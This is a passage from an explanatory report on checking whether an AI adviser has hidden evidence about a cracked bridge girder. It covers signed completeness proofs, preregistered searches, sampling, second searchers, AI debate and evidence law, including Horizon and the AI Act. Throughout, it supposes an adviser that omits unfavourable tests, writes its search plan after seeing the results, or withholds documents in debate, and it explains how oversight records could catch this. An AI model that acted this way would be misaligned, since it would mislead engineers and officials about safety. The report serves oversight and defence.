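3. The laboratory signed the pairs 20 and 35, 35 and 50, and 50 and 80, so there is no other test in between.

To hide the test at 35 centimetres, the adviser would need a signature for the pair 20 and 50, which the laboratory never made. Signed pairs can also prove that a range contains no tests. If the city asks about 55 to 75 centimetres, the signed pair 50 and 80 proves that there are none.

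Devanbu and colleagues used a Merkle tree instead of separate pairs. The owner signs only the root, and the publisher uses hashes to show that the results and their two neighbours are adjacent in the tree.

But the proof reveals the neighbours, which might belong to another client. *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues, 2005) shows how to avoid this. In a simplified version, the laboratory picks a random secret for the test at position 20. It hashes the secret 79 times in a row, one less than the distance from 20 to an upper limit of 100, and signs the result. To prove that the hidden position is below 30, the adviser sends the value after 9 hashings. The city hashes it another 70 times and compares the result with the signed one.

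An adviser that tried this with the test at 35 would fail because the laboratory hashed that secret only 64 times. The adviser would need a value six steps before the secret, and nobody can run a hash function backwards.

If the laboratory later adds a test at 42, its old signature on the pair 35 and 50 is still valid, and the adviser could use it to hide the new test. The laboratory therefore has to date each version of the list, and the city has to insist on the latest one.

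These proofs are very strong, but they prove only that the answer matches the signed list, and the laboratory decides what goes on that list. If the laboratory ran a test at 42 but never entered it, the signed pair 35 and 50 will still indicate that there was no such test.

Relevance also can't be specified as a range of numbers. The city can ask for tests between 30 and 60 centimetres, but no sorted list has a range for "everything that bears on whether girder 7 is safe". The city can approximate that range with exact fields, such as the girder's number, the type of record and the date, but it would miss a repair invoice filed under "span 2" and a welder's email that mentions "the noisy beam".

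### Fixing the search before seeing the results

When relevance is a matter of judgement, the adviser can at least set its rules before it knows which results they will favour. It writes down the question, the collections it will search, the search terms and the rules for including a document. A trusted time stamp on the hash of this plan shows that the plan existed before the search began.

For the bridge, the plan might include every inspection, test and repair record since 2015 that mentions girder 7 or its span, whatever the result. Searching for "girder 7" is fairer than searching for "crack girder 7", which would favour the positive ultrasonic tests.

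Medicine has tried this on a large scale by asking researchers to register trials in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each with direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of "negative" publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015) reports that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

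Registration could reduce the success rate because it stops researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, such as strokes or blood pressure. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If they have to name one outcome in advance, the chance stays at 5 per cent.

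Of the explanations Kaplan and Irvin tested, the registration requirement was most strongly associated with the decline. They conclude that neither a fall in industry sponsorship nor more frequent comparisons with active treatments easily explains it (quoted in beSpacific's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Increased over Time*). According to BMJ (2015), publication bias didn't explain it either, since 88 per cent of the trials were published.

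But ordinary treatment of heart disease also improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to show a benefit, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. A before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't separate these causes from the effect of registration. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57 to 8 per cent, but it shouldn't be credited with all of it.

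An AI adviser could also evade registration more easily than a medical researcher could. A trial takes years, but an adviser can search in seconds, look at the results and then write a plan that fits them. The file server's log would expose this if it showed searches from before the plan's time stamp. Or the operator could register five plans, run all five and submit the one he likes. The city can prevent that by numbering the plans, as the laboratory numbers its tests.

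Training is harder to deal with, because a model that has learned from the published literature has effectively seen many of the results and so might pick search terms that favour a conclusion. This matters less for the city's private bridge files, which the model probably hasn't seen.

### Checking what the adviser rejected

The engineer can also check what the adviser left out. Suppose the registered search returns 400 documents and the adviser marks only 12 as relevant. She can't read the other 388 in an hour, but she or a colleague could skim a random sample of them. Lawyers who search large archives call this an elusion test.

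If 19 of the rejected documents (about 5 per cent) are relevant, a random sample of 30 will miss all of them about 21 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 about 4 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing relevant in 60, she can be fairly confident that the adviser hasn't rejected many relevant documents.

Sampling is a good way to detect a biased or careless adviser, but she can't use it to rule out that the adviser rejected one crucial document. If the only important item in the pile is the 2024 report that calls the crack a scratch in the paint, a sample of 60 has only a 15 per cent chance of including it.

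The city should draw the sample itself, after the adviser has submitted its final list. Otherwise, the adviser might predict which documents the city will check, sort those correctly, and still hide others.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, a record kept by a second writer exposed nearly all the omissions from agents' own logs. The engineer should use such a record to find and read whatever the adviser opened but didn't cite, before checking any random sample. But the record can't reveal a document that no search returned.

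### Searching again

A second searcher can find such documents, and the overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the adviser finds 20 relevant documents, a second searcher finds 25, and 15 appear in both sets. The second searcher found 15 of the adviser's 20, or three-quarters, so he probably found about three-quarters of all the relevant documents. If 25 is three-quarters of the total, the total is about 33. The two searches found 30 different documents, so about three are still missing.

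Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark some of the fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The method assumes the two catches are independent, but document searches often aren't.

Suppose the city's files contain 60 relevant documents, but 30 are scans of old paper reports whose text search engines can't read. Two searchers each find 24 of the other 30, with 19 in common. The calculation estimates the total as 24 × 24 ÷ 19, or about 30. Together the searchers have found 29 documents, so the city will conclude that only one is missing, when 31 are. The close agreement between the searches makes the estimate look reliable.

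Any blind spot the two searchers share has this effect. They might use the same index, or they might be copies of one AI model that both read "G7" as a group of countries instead of a girder. Asking five copies would make the agreement look stronger but would still find none of the scans.

The city can test for this by picking, say, ten records it already knows are relevant, including a scan, a drawing and an email, and counting how many of them each search returns. If both searches miss the scan, someone needs to check the paper files.

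Evidence from a source that doesn't depend on the search index can also help. The laboratory billed the city or the contractor for its work, so an invoice for ten tests would establish the total even if the laboratory never numbered the tests. The inspector might remember a report that nobody digitised.

### Asking an opponent for the missing evidence

An opposing AI can look for omissions more aggressively than a second searcher. The city gives it the adviser's recommendation and access to the same files, and asks for the strongest evidence the adviser left out. If it finds the 2024 report, the engineer can open the signed original herself, so she doesn't need to trust the opposing AI.

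If the opponent's search finds nothing, that is weaker evidence. Suppose the chance that the adviser omitted a decisive document is 20 per cent before the search, and the opponent would find such a document 70 per cent of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of an omission falls to 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but nobody knows how likely an opponent is to find such a document in a bridge archive.

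Experiments on AI debate give some idea of how much an opponent helps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI models read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who hadn't read the story. A program marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time with the debate and 60 per cent without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

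Verifying quotations doesn't stop a debater from quoting one sentence and leaving out the next, but the opponent has read the same story and can quote the missing sentence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped judges most clearly in tasks like this one, where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was mixed.

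Later work has moved towards disputes that go beyond a single text. In 2025, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate than people who consulted one. The improvement was smaller than in the story experiment, but the comparison is tougher because a single adviser is better than no help.

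By 2026, some debate systems had added search tools. Mahmud and colleagues accept that such systems improve factual accuracy, but object that the experiments treat searching as a supporting tool and not as a strategic choice that affects the outcome. That choice is the main concern for the bridge, since a debater that searches the files might find the 2024 report and withhold it because it hurts its own side.

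The game's results are also a reason to use different models for different jobs. Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first of the five as a receiver but fourth as a sender, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second as a sender and fourth as a receiver. The city might want a strong persuader as the opponent and a different model to help the engineer assess the arguments. These were mostly small, cheap models, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact ranking.

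In the story experiment, all the evidence was in one text that both debaters had. If neither the adviser nor its opponent can read the scanned reports, they could have a long, well-sourced argument about the half of the archive that doesn't contain the relevant evidence.

### From the city's archive to the open web

The city controls its bridge archive, so it can use nearly all of these methods there. It can number records, sign the list, keep the search log, draw random samples and give an opponent the same access as the adviser. It still has to make sure that laboratories and contractors submit everything, for example by refusing to pay for a test until the signed result is in the archive.

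The adviser may also need the open web, for instance to check whether girders of this type have failed elsewhere, but nobody has a list of every relevant page on it. A completeness proof from a search company could at most cover that company's index, and a random sample of search results can't include pages that the index lacks. The engineer also can't safely treat missing evidence as unfavourable, because perhaps nobody published it.

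Registering the question and search terms still helps on the web, because it stops the adviser from changing them after seeing the results. A search log kept by the city's gateway shows what the adviser looked for and what it ignored. A second search is most useful if it runs on a different index. An opposing AI can still refute the recommendation with one good document, but if it doesn't find one, that should reassure the engineer less than it would in the archive.

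Some parts of the web are nearly closed collections, such as trial registries, court dockets and official accident registers. The FDA's files were such a collection for antidepressants, and they included the failed trials that journals had left out. If a national register of bridge failures exists, the adviser should search it before the rest of the web and report the total. If the adviser says the register lists 14 failures of this type of girder since 1990 and attaches all 14, the engineer can check that by counting.

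## What do courts and regulators accept these records as proof of?

Courts and regulators mostly accept provenance records as proof that an item is what somebody claims it is and that nobody has changed it. EU law also lets a judge presume that certain signed files came from the named company or existed at the stated time. Under these rules, a signature does not prove that the contents are true. English criminal courts came close to accepting computer records as proof that their contents were true, and they convicted hundreds of innocent people.

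### The inspector's report in court

Suppose the city closes the bridge, and a haulage firm sues for lost business in a US federal court. To use the inspector's report as evidence, the city has to authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is the inspector's report. The inspector could testify that he wrote it. Even if the firm accepts that the report is his, it can still argue that girder 7 has no crack.

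The city's use of the report in court depends on what it wants to prove. If it only wants to show that it had a reason to close the bridge, it can present the report as a warning it received, even if the warning was wrong. If it wants to prove that the crack existed, the report is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. The city would have to call the inspector or use an exception, such as the one for business records. That exception requires, among other things, that someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the inspection, and that the firm routinely makes such records.

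US courts usually treat a sensor's raw output, such as the strain readings, as outside the hearsay rule because no person made a statement. The haulage firm would have to challenge the gauge's reliability instead.

### What a hash certificate settles

Since December 2017, two U.S. federal evidence rules have let parties authenticate digital evidence with a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13), as published by U.S. Courts, covers records from "an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under both rules, the certificate must come from a qualified person, and the other side must receive advance notice.

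The certificate for a copy normally relies on a hash. A technician copies the sensor's memory card, computes the hashes of the original and the copy, and certifies that they match. JD Supra explains that this largely removes the need to pay a forensic expert to testify. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* adds that a qualified person can also use a mismatch to certify that a copy has been altered. A matching hash shows that the copy is identical to the original, but it doesn't show that the sensor's readings were right.

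Under Rule 902(13), certifying a spreadsheet establishes "only that the output came from the computer", according to the official note to the rule, quoted in Logikcull's *New Amendments Bring Federal Rules of Evidence Into the 21st Century*. The other side can still object that the figures are unreliable, even though the rule mentions an accurate result.

A party can also still object to certified records as hearsay. As Joseph notes in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, a 902(13) certificate follows the procedure for certifying business records but does not require the business-records foundation. The city could therefore authenticate a database export containing the inspector's typed notes without showing that he wrote them promptly or as a matter of routine. To use the notes to prove a crack existed, it would have to show those things separately.

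### The stalled American proposals on AI evidence

An AI adviser's recommendation resembles an expert's opinion, and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable. But Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the rule doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for example when the witness only ran the AI system. Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules.

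The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Most commenters found the term too broad, so a revised draft from May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. The city would have to show, ordinarily through an expert, that the adviser's output helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied.

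The haulage firm could use the requirement of sufficient data to challenge an adviser that had used two ultrasonic tests out of ten. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should also consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, which is the closest the draft comes to addressing gaps in a log.

But Rule 707 isn't law and may never become law. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it, and the committee above it sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), open until February 2027, includes only two evidence rules, 104 and 902. The change to 902 concerns the public records of Native American tribes, not AI.

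In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, expert panellists struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software, Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

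A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with deepfakes. If the contractor claims that AI generated the photograph of the crack, he would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree with him. The city would then have to prove that the photograph is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. According to the draft's note, testimony from a witness who knows the scene ordinarily won't be enough, because an honest witness can mistake a deepfake for the real thing. A camera's content credential would probably be useful at this stage. The city couldn't avoid the inquiry by using a hash certificate, since the draft also covers items authenticated under Rule 902.

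The committee is keeping this draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Baker Botts reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge. At the Boston meeting, OpenAI and Meta warned that fabricated recordings would become harder to identify (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence*, 2026). Both points may be right, because judges can't report deepfakes that nobody noticed.

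Judges can already stop lawyers from baselessly calling evidence fake. Furman's committee cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a court overturned a verdict after the defence told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The contractor would risk the same result by making that argument about a photograph just because it lacks a credential.

### What EU law presumes

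EU law gives some signatures and time stamps a head start in court. Under its regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, an electronic seal is a company's equivalent of a personal signature. A seal or time stamp is "qualified" if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and comes from a provider that a national authority supervises and lists. The presumptions are narrow:

- For a qualified seal, Article 35(2) presumes the integrity of the data and the correctness of their origin.
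- For a qualified time stamp, Article 41(2) presumes that the date and time are accurate and that the data bound to them are intact.
- For a qualified electronic ledger, Article 45k(2), added in 2024, presumes that the records are intact and in their accurate chronological order.

If the laboratory puts a qualified seal on an ultrasonic result, a court in the EU presumes that the laboratory issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who disputes this has to bring evidence. The court doesn't presume that the probe worked or that the laboratory disclosed its other nine results. A qualified time stamp also doesn't prove when the test took place.

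An ordinary signature, such as one from a camera without a qualified certificate, gets no such presumption. But a court can't reject a seal or time stamp solely because it is electronic or unqualified, so the city can still use one and argue that it is reliable.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes using these presumptions for AI agents' logs. A program would sit between the agent and its tools, record every request, and regularly send a checkpoint to a qualified time-stamping service. Racioppi claims that an auditor could then verify the log's integrity and completeness without trusting the operator. The time stamps would support only the integrity claim. Completeness would depend on the agent having no other route to its tools and on the operator not suppressing entries before a checkpoint, a limit that Racioppi acknowledges. The system, which comes from his company, is unfinished and has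 no test results yet.

### The Post Office and the computer it believed

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who managed local branches, were liable for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office made them pay and often prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

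A change in the law made these cases easier to bring. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. That presumption seems reasonable for a shop's till receipt, but a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of its faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence, including Fujitsu's log of known errors.

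In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained many bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He called the original version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found the next version only slightly better, and the one introduced in 2017 far better.

The case involved two different failures, and signatures would have helped with only one of them.

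#### Intact records that were wrong

In 2015, a subpostmaster at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't respond properly, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Her accounts showed £32,000 received, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Nobody had tampered with the four entries, so a hash chain over them would have passed every check.

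Fujitsu protected its audit archive with checksums, a simpler way to detect changes than the signatures described in this report. It computed a checksum for each file when storing it and compared the checksum when retrieving the file. Fujitsu staff described these checks in witness statements for prosecutions. The checks were evidence that the archived files hadn't changed since storage, but not that the original entries were correct.

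The Post Office also didn't usually consult the full audit data before deciding that a subpostmaster owed money. Even the standard extracts could mislead. At the Lepton branch in 2012, Horizon reversed a phone bill payment after a system failure, but the extract made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed it. The fuller data showed that the reversal was automatic.

#### Records that Fujitsu could change

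In the original Horizon system, Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Some inserted transactions could appear under the subpostmaster's own user name. In the later online system, staff with some privileged accounts could still change the central database of branch transactions. The Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible.

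A signature that only the subpostmaster could make would have helped here, because Fujitsu couldn't have forged it. The audit archive was less useful against inserted transactions, since it would preserve them in the same way as real ones.

The judgment led the Court of Appeal to quash 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption, which was still law when the call closed. The ministry distinguished records that software generates from material it merely captures, such as text messages and photographs.

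In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed that the ministry adopt a more demanding approach, in which a party relying on a computer's records would first disclose the system's known faults, its security standards and evidence of how well it was managed. This would greatly help someone in the Dalmellington subpostmaster's position. She couldn't have proved a bug from her own screen, but with a list of other branches that had duplicate deliveries, her lawyer would have known where to look.

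### The AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The bridge adviser might count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components used to manage road traffic.

The duty hasn't started yet. Zhao and colleagues report that a 2026 amending regulation delayed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include road traffic, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

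Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. It doesn't require hashes, signatures or outside checkpoints, and for most systems it doesn't list particular events to log. Remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, are an exception. They must log the inputs that led to a match but don't have to log inputs that produced no match, so someone investigating missed matches might find nothing to examine.

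The Act requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That may be too short if the adviser recommended keeping a bridge open, because an inquiry could begin years later.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international draft on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Only the European one is meant to have legal effect under the Act. If the Commission approves it and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

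Zhao and colleagues reviewed guidance as of September 2026 and found that standards bodies were still drafting rules on logging. The drafts they could read didn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. One draft on authorising AI agents, from a working group of the internet's main standards body, requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to include the requested action. But its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields might show that the bridge adviser opened a document, but not which one.

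### Marking duties in Europe and California

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, pictures, sound and video it produces in a form that software can detect, with exceptions for technical limits and minor editing. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that Google already watermarks text from its Gemini app and that Anthropic has announced plans to do so for future Claude models. Such a watermark gives only a probability that a particular model wrote the text.

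A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50, which is mandatory. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the code among the EU's instruments under December 2025, when the Commission published the first draft. That draft recommended several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique was reliable enough.

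California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden data identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation in pictures, video and sound, and offer the public a free detection tool. The act doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start date from January to August 2026 and set later dates for other businesses. From 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip data that follow widely used standards. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to embed such data.

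The platform rule could be the most useful part for the city, because websites often strip credentials from pictures when they process them. But both laws deal mainly with where a file came from, not whether it is accurate.

### Which questions the rules address

The table compares each rule with the seven questions that the engineer can ask about any item.

| Rule | Questions it addresses | Status in late 2026 |
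|---|---|---|
| US Rule 901 | Who made it, and sometimes whether it is unchanged | In force |
| US Rule 902(13) | What process produced it | In force |
| US Rule 902(14) | Whether a copy is unchanged | In force |
| Draft US Rule 707 | What steps produced it, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is likely to be true | Stalled |
| Draft US Rule 901(c) | Whether it is authentic, which covers origin and alteration | In reserve |
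| eIDAS Article 35 | Who sealed it and whether it is unchanged | In force |
| eIDAS Article 41 | When it existed and whether it is unchanged | In force |
| eIDAS Article 45k | In what order records entered a ledger and whether they are unchanged | In force |
| AI Act Article 12 | What steps the system took | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 50 | Whether AI made it | Applies since August 2026 |
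| California's AI Transparency Act | Which system made it and when | First duties set for August 2026, others for 2027 and 2028 |

None of these rules requires a second writer or requires an AI adviser to show that its sources are complete. The Post Office presumption isn't in the table because it doesn't address any of the questions. It let courts assume a record was true until a defendant found evidence against it.

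### How courts already deal with missing evidence

Courts have other tools against selective evidence, but these work mainly after a dispute has begun. Under US Rule 106, if one side presents part of a statement, the other can insist on any other part or statement that fairness requires. The haulage firm could try to use this rule if the city presented one page of the inspector's report, but it would first have to know that the other pages exist.

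Discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, can reveal more. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an expert witness used an AI tool to narrow down the defendants' documents. Scarinci Hollenbeck reports that a magistrate judge ordered her side to produce the prompts, because how she selected the documents was part of her method. That reasoning would apply well to the bridge adviser's search terms, but the order is on hold while a more senior judge reviews it.

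The firm also describes a Texas case about a fatal explosion, in which an engineer testifying for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history. One prompt asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". A five-page document led the opposing lawyers to the history. It was in a 14,000-page production they received the day before they questioned him, and a document can be easy to miss in a production that large.

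Ontario may require such disclosure from the start. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties reveal the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Some lawyers replied that existing rules already cover this. The proposal was awaiting the Attorney General's approval in November 2026.

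### Should the law require a second record?

The best argument for keeping a second record is that the person who needs it usually can't create it later. The Dalmellington subpostmaster, for example, couldn't film her screen after the fact. Zhao and colleagues proved that a signed log can't by itself show that it is complete, and their proof applies to any log an operator keeps under Article 12.

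Storage costs are a weak objection to keeping these records. If the adviser opens 40 documents a day, or 14,600 a year, a one-kilobyte entry for each, including the document's hash, would take up about 15 megabytes a year. Full copies at five megabytes each would take up 73 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Staff cost much more, because someone has to run the gateway, adapt the comparison to each log format and investigate mismatches, many of which will be harmless. A large city can afford this, but a village council that uses an AI adviser twice a year may not be able to.

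Privacy is a more serious objection. A second record of everything the adviser read could include medical details, or the name of a welder who reported bad work in confidence, and it gives a thief another copy to steal. Racioppi suggests storing hashes of sensitive values, so that the operator can later reveal a value and prove that it matches. But anyone with the contractor's staff list could hash every name on it and find the match. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. The record still shows when the adviser acted, which may be enough to identify someone.

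Independence is also hard to regulate, because a formally separate second writer may not be very independent if the operator chooses and pays that writer. The city's own file server avoids this problem, but only when the adviser uses the city's archive.

A duty to provide *complete* sources would be harder to justify. Nobody can list everything relevant on the open web, so a company could comply only by making a claim it can't support or by giving the recipient far too many documents to read. A narrower duty, requiring the adviser to state which collections it searched, what terms it used, how many results it got and how many it opened, would be workable. The recipient could check that statement against the second record, and a false statement could have legal consequences.

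The case for requiring both the statement and the second record seems strong for high-risk systems, such as one that advises on closing bridges. The burden is small compared with the harm from a wrongful closure or a collapse, and the law could limit who may read the record. For an AI that recommends restaurants, the same requirement would mean collecting a lot of personal information to settle disputes that few people would bring.
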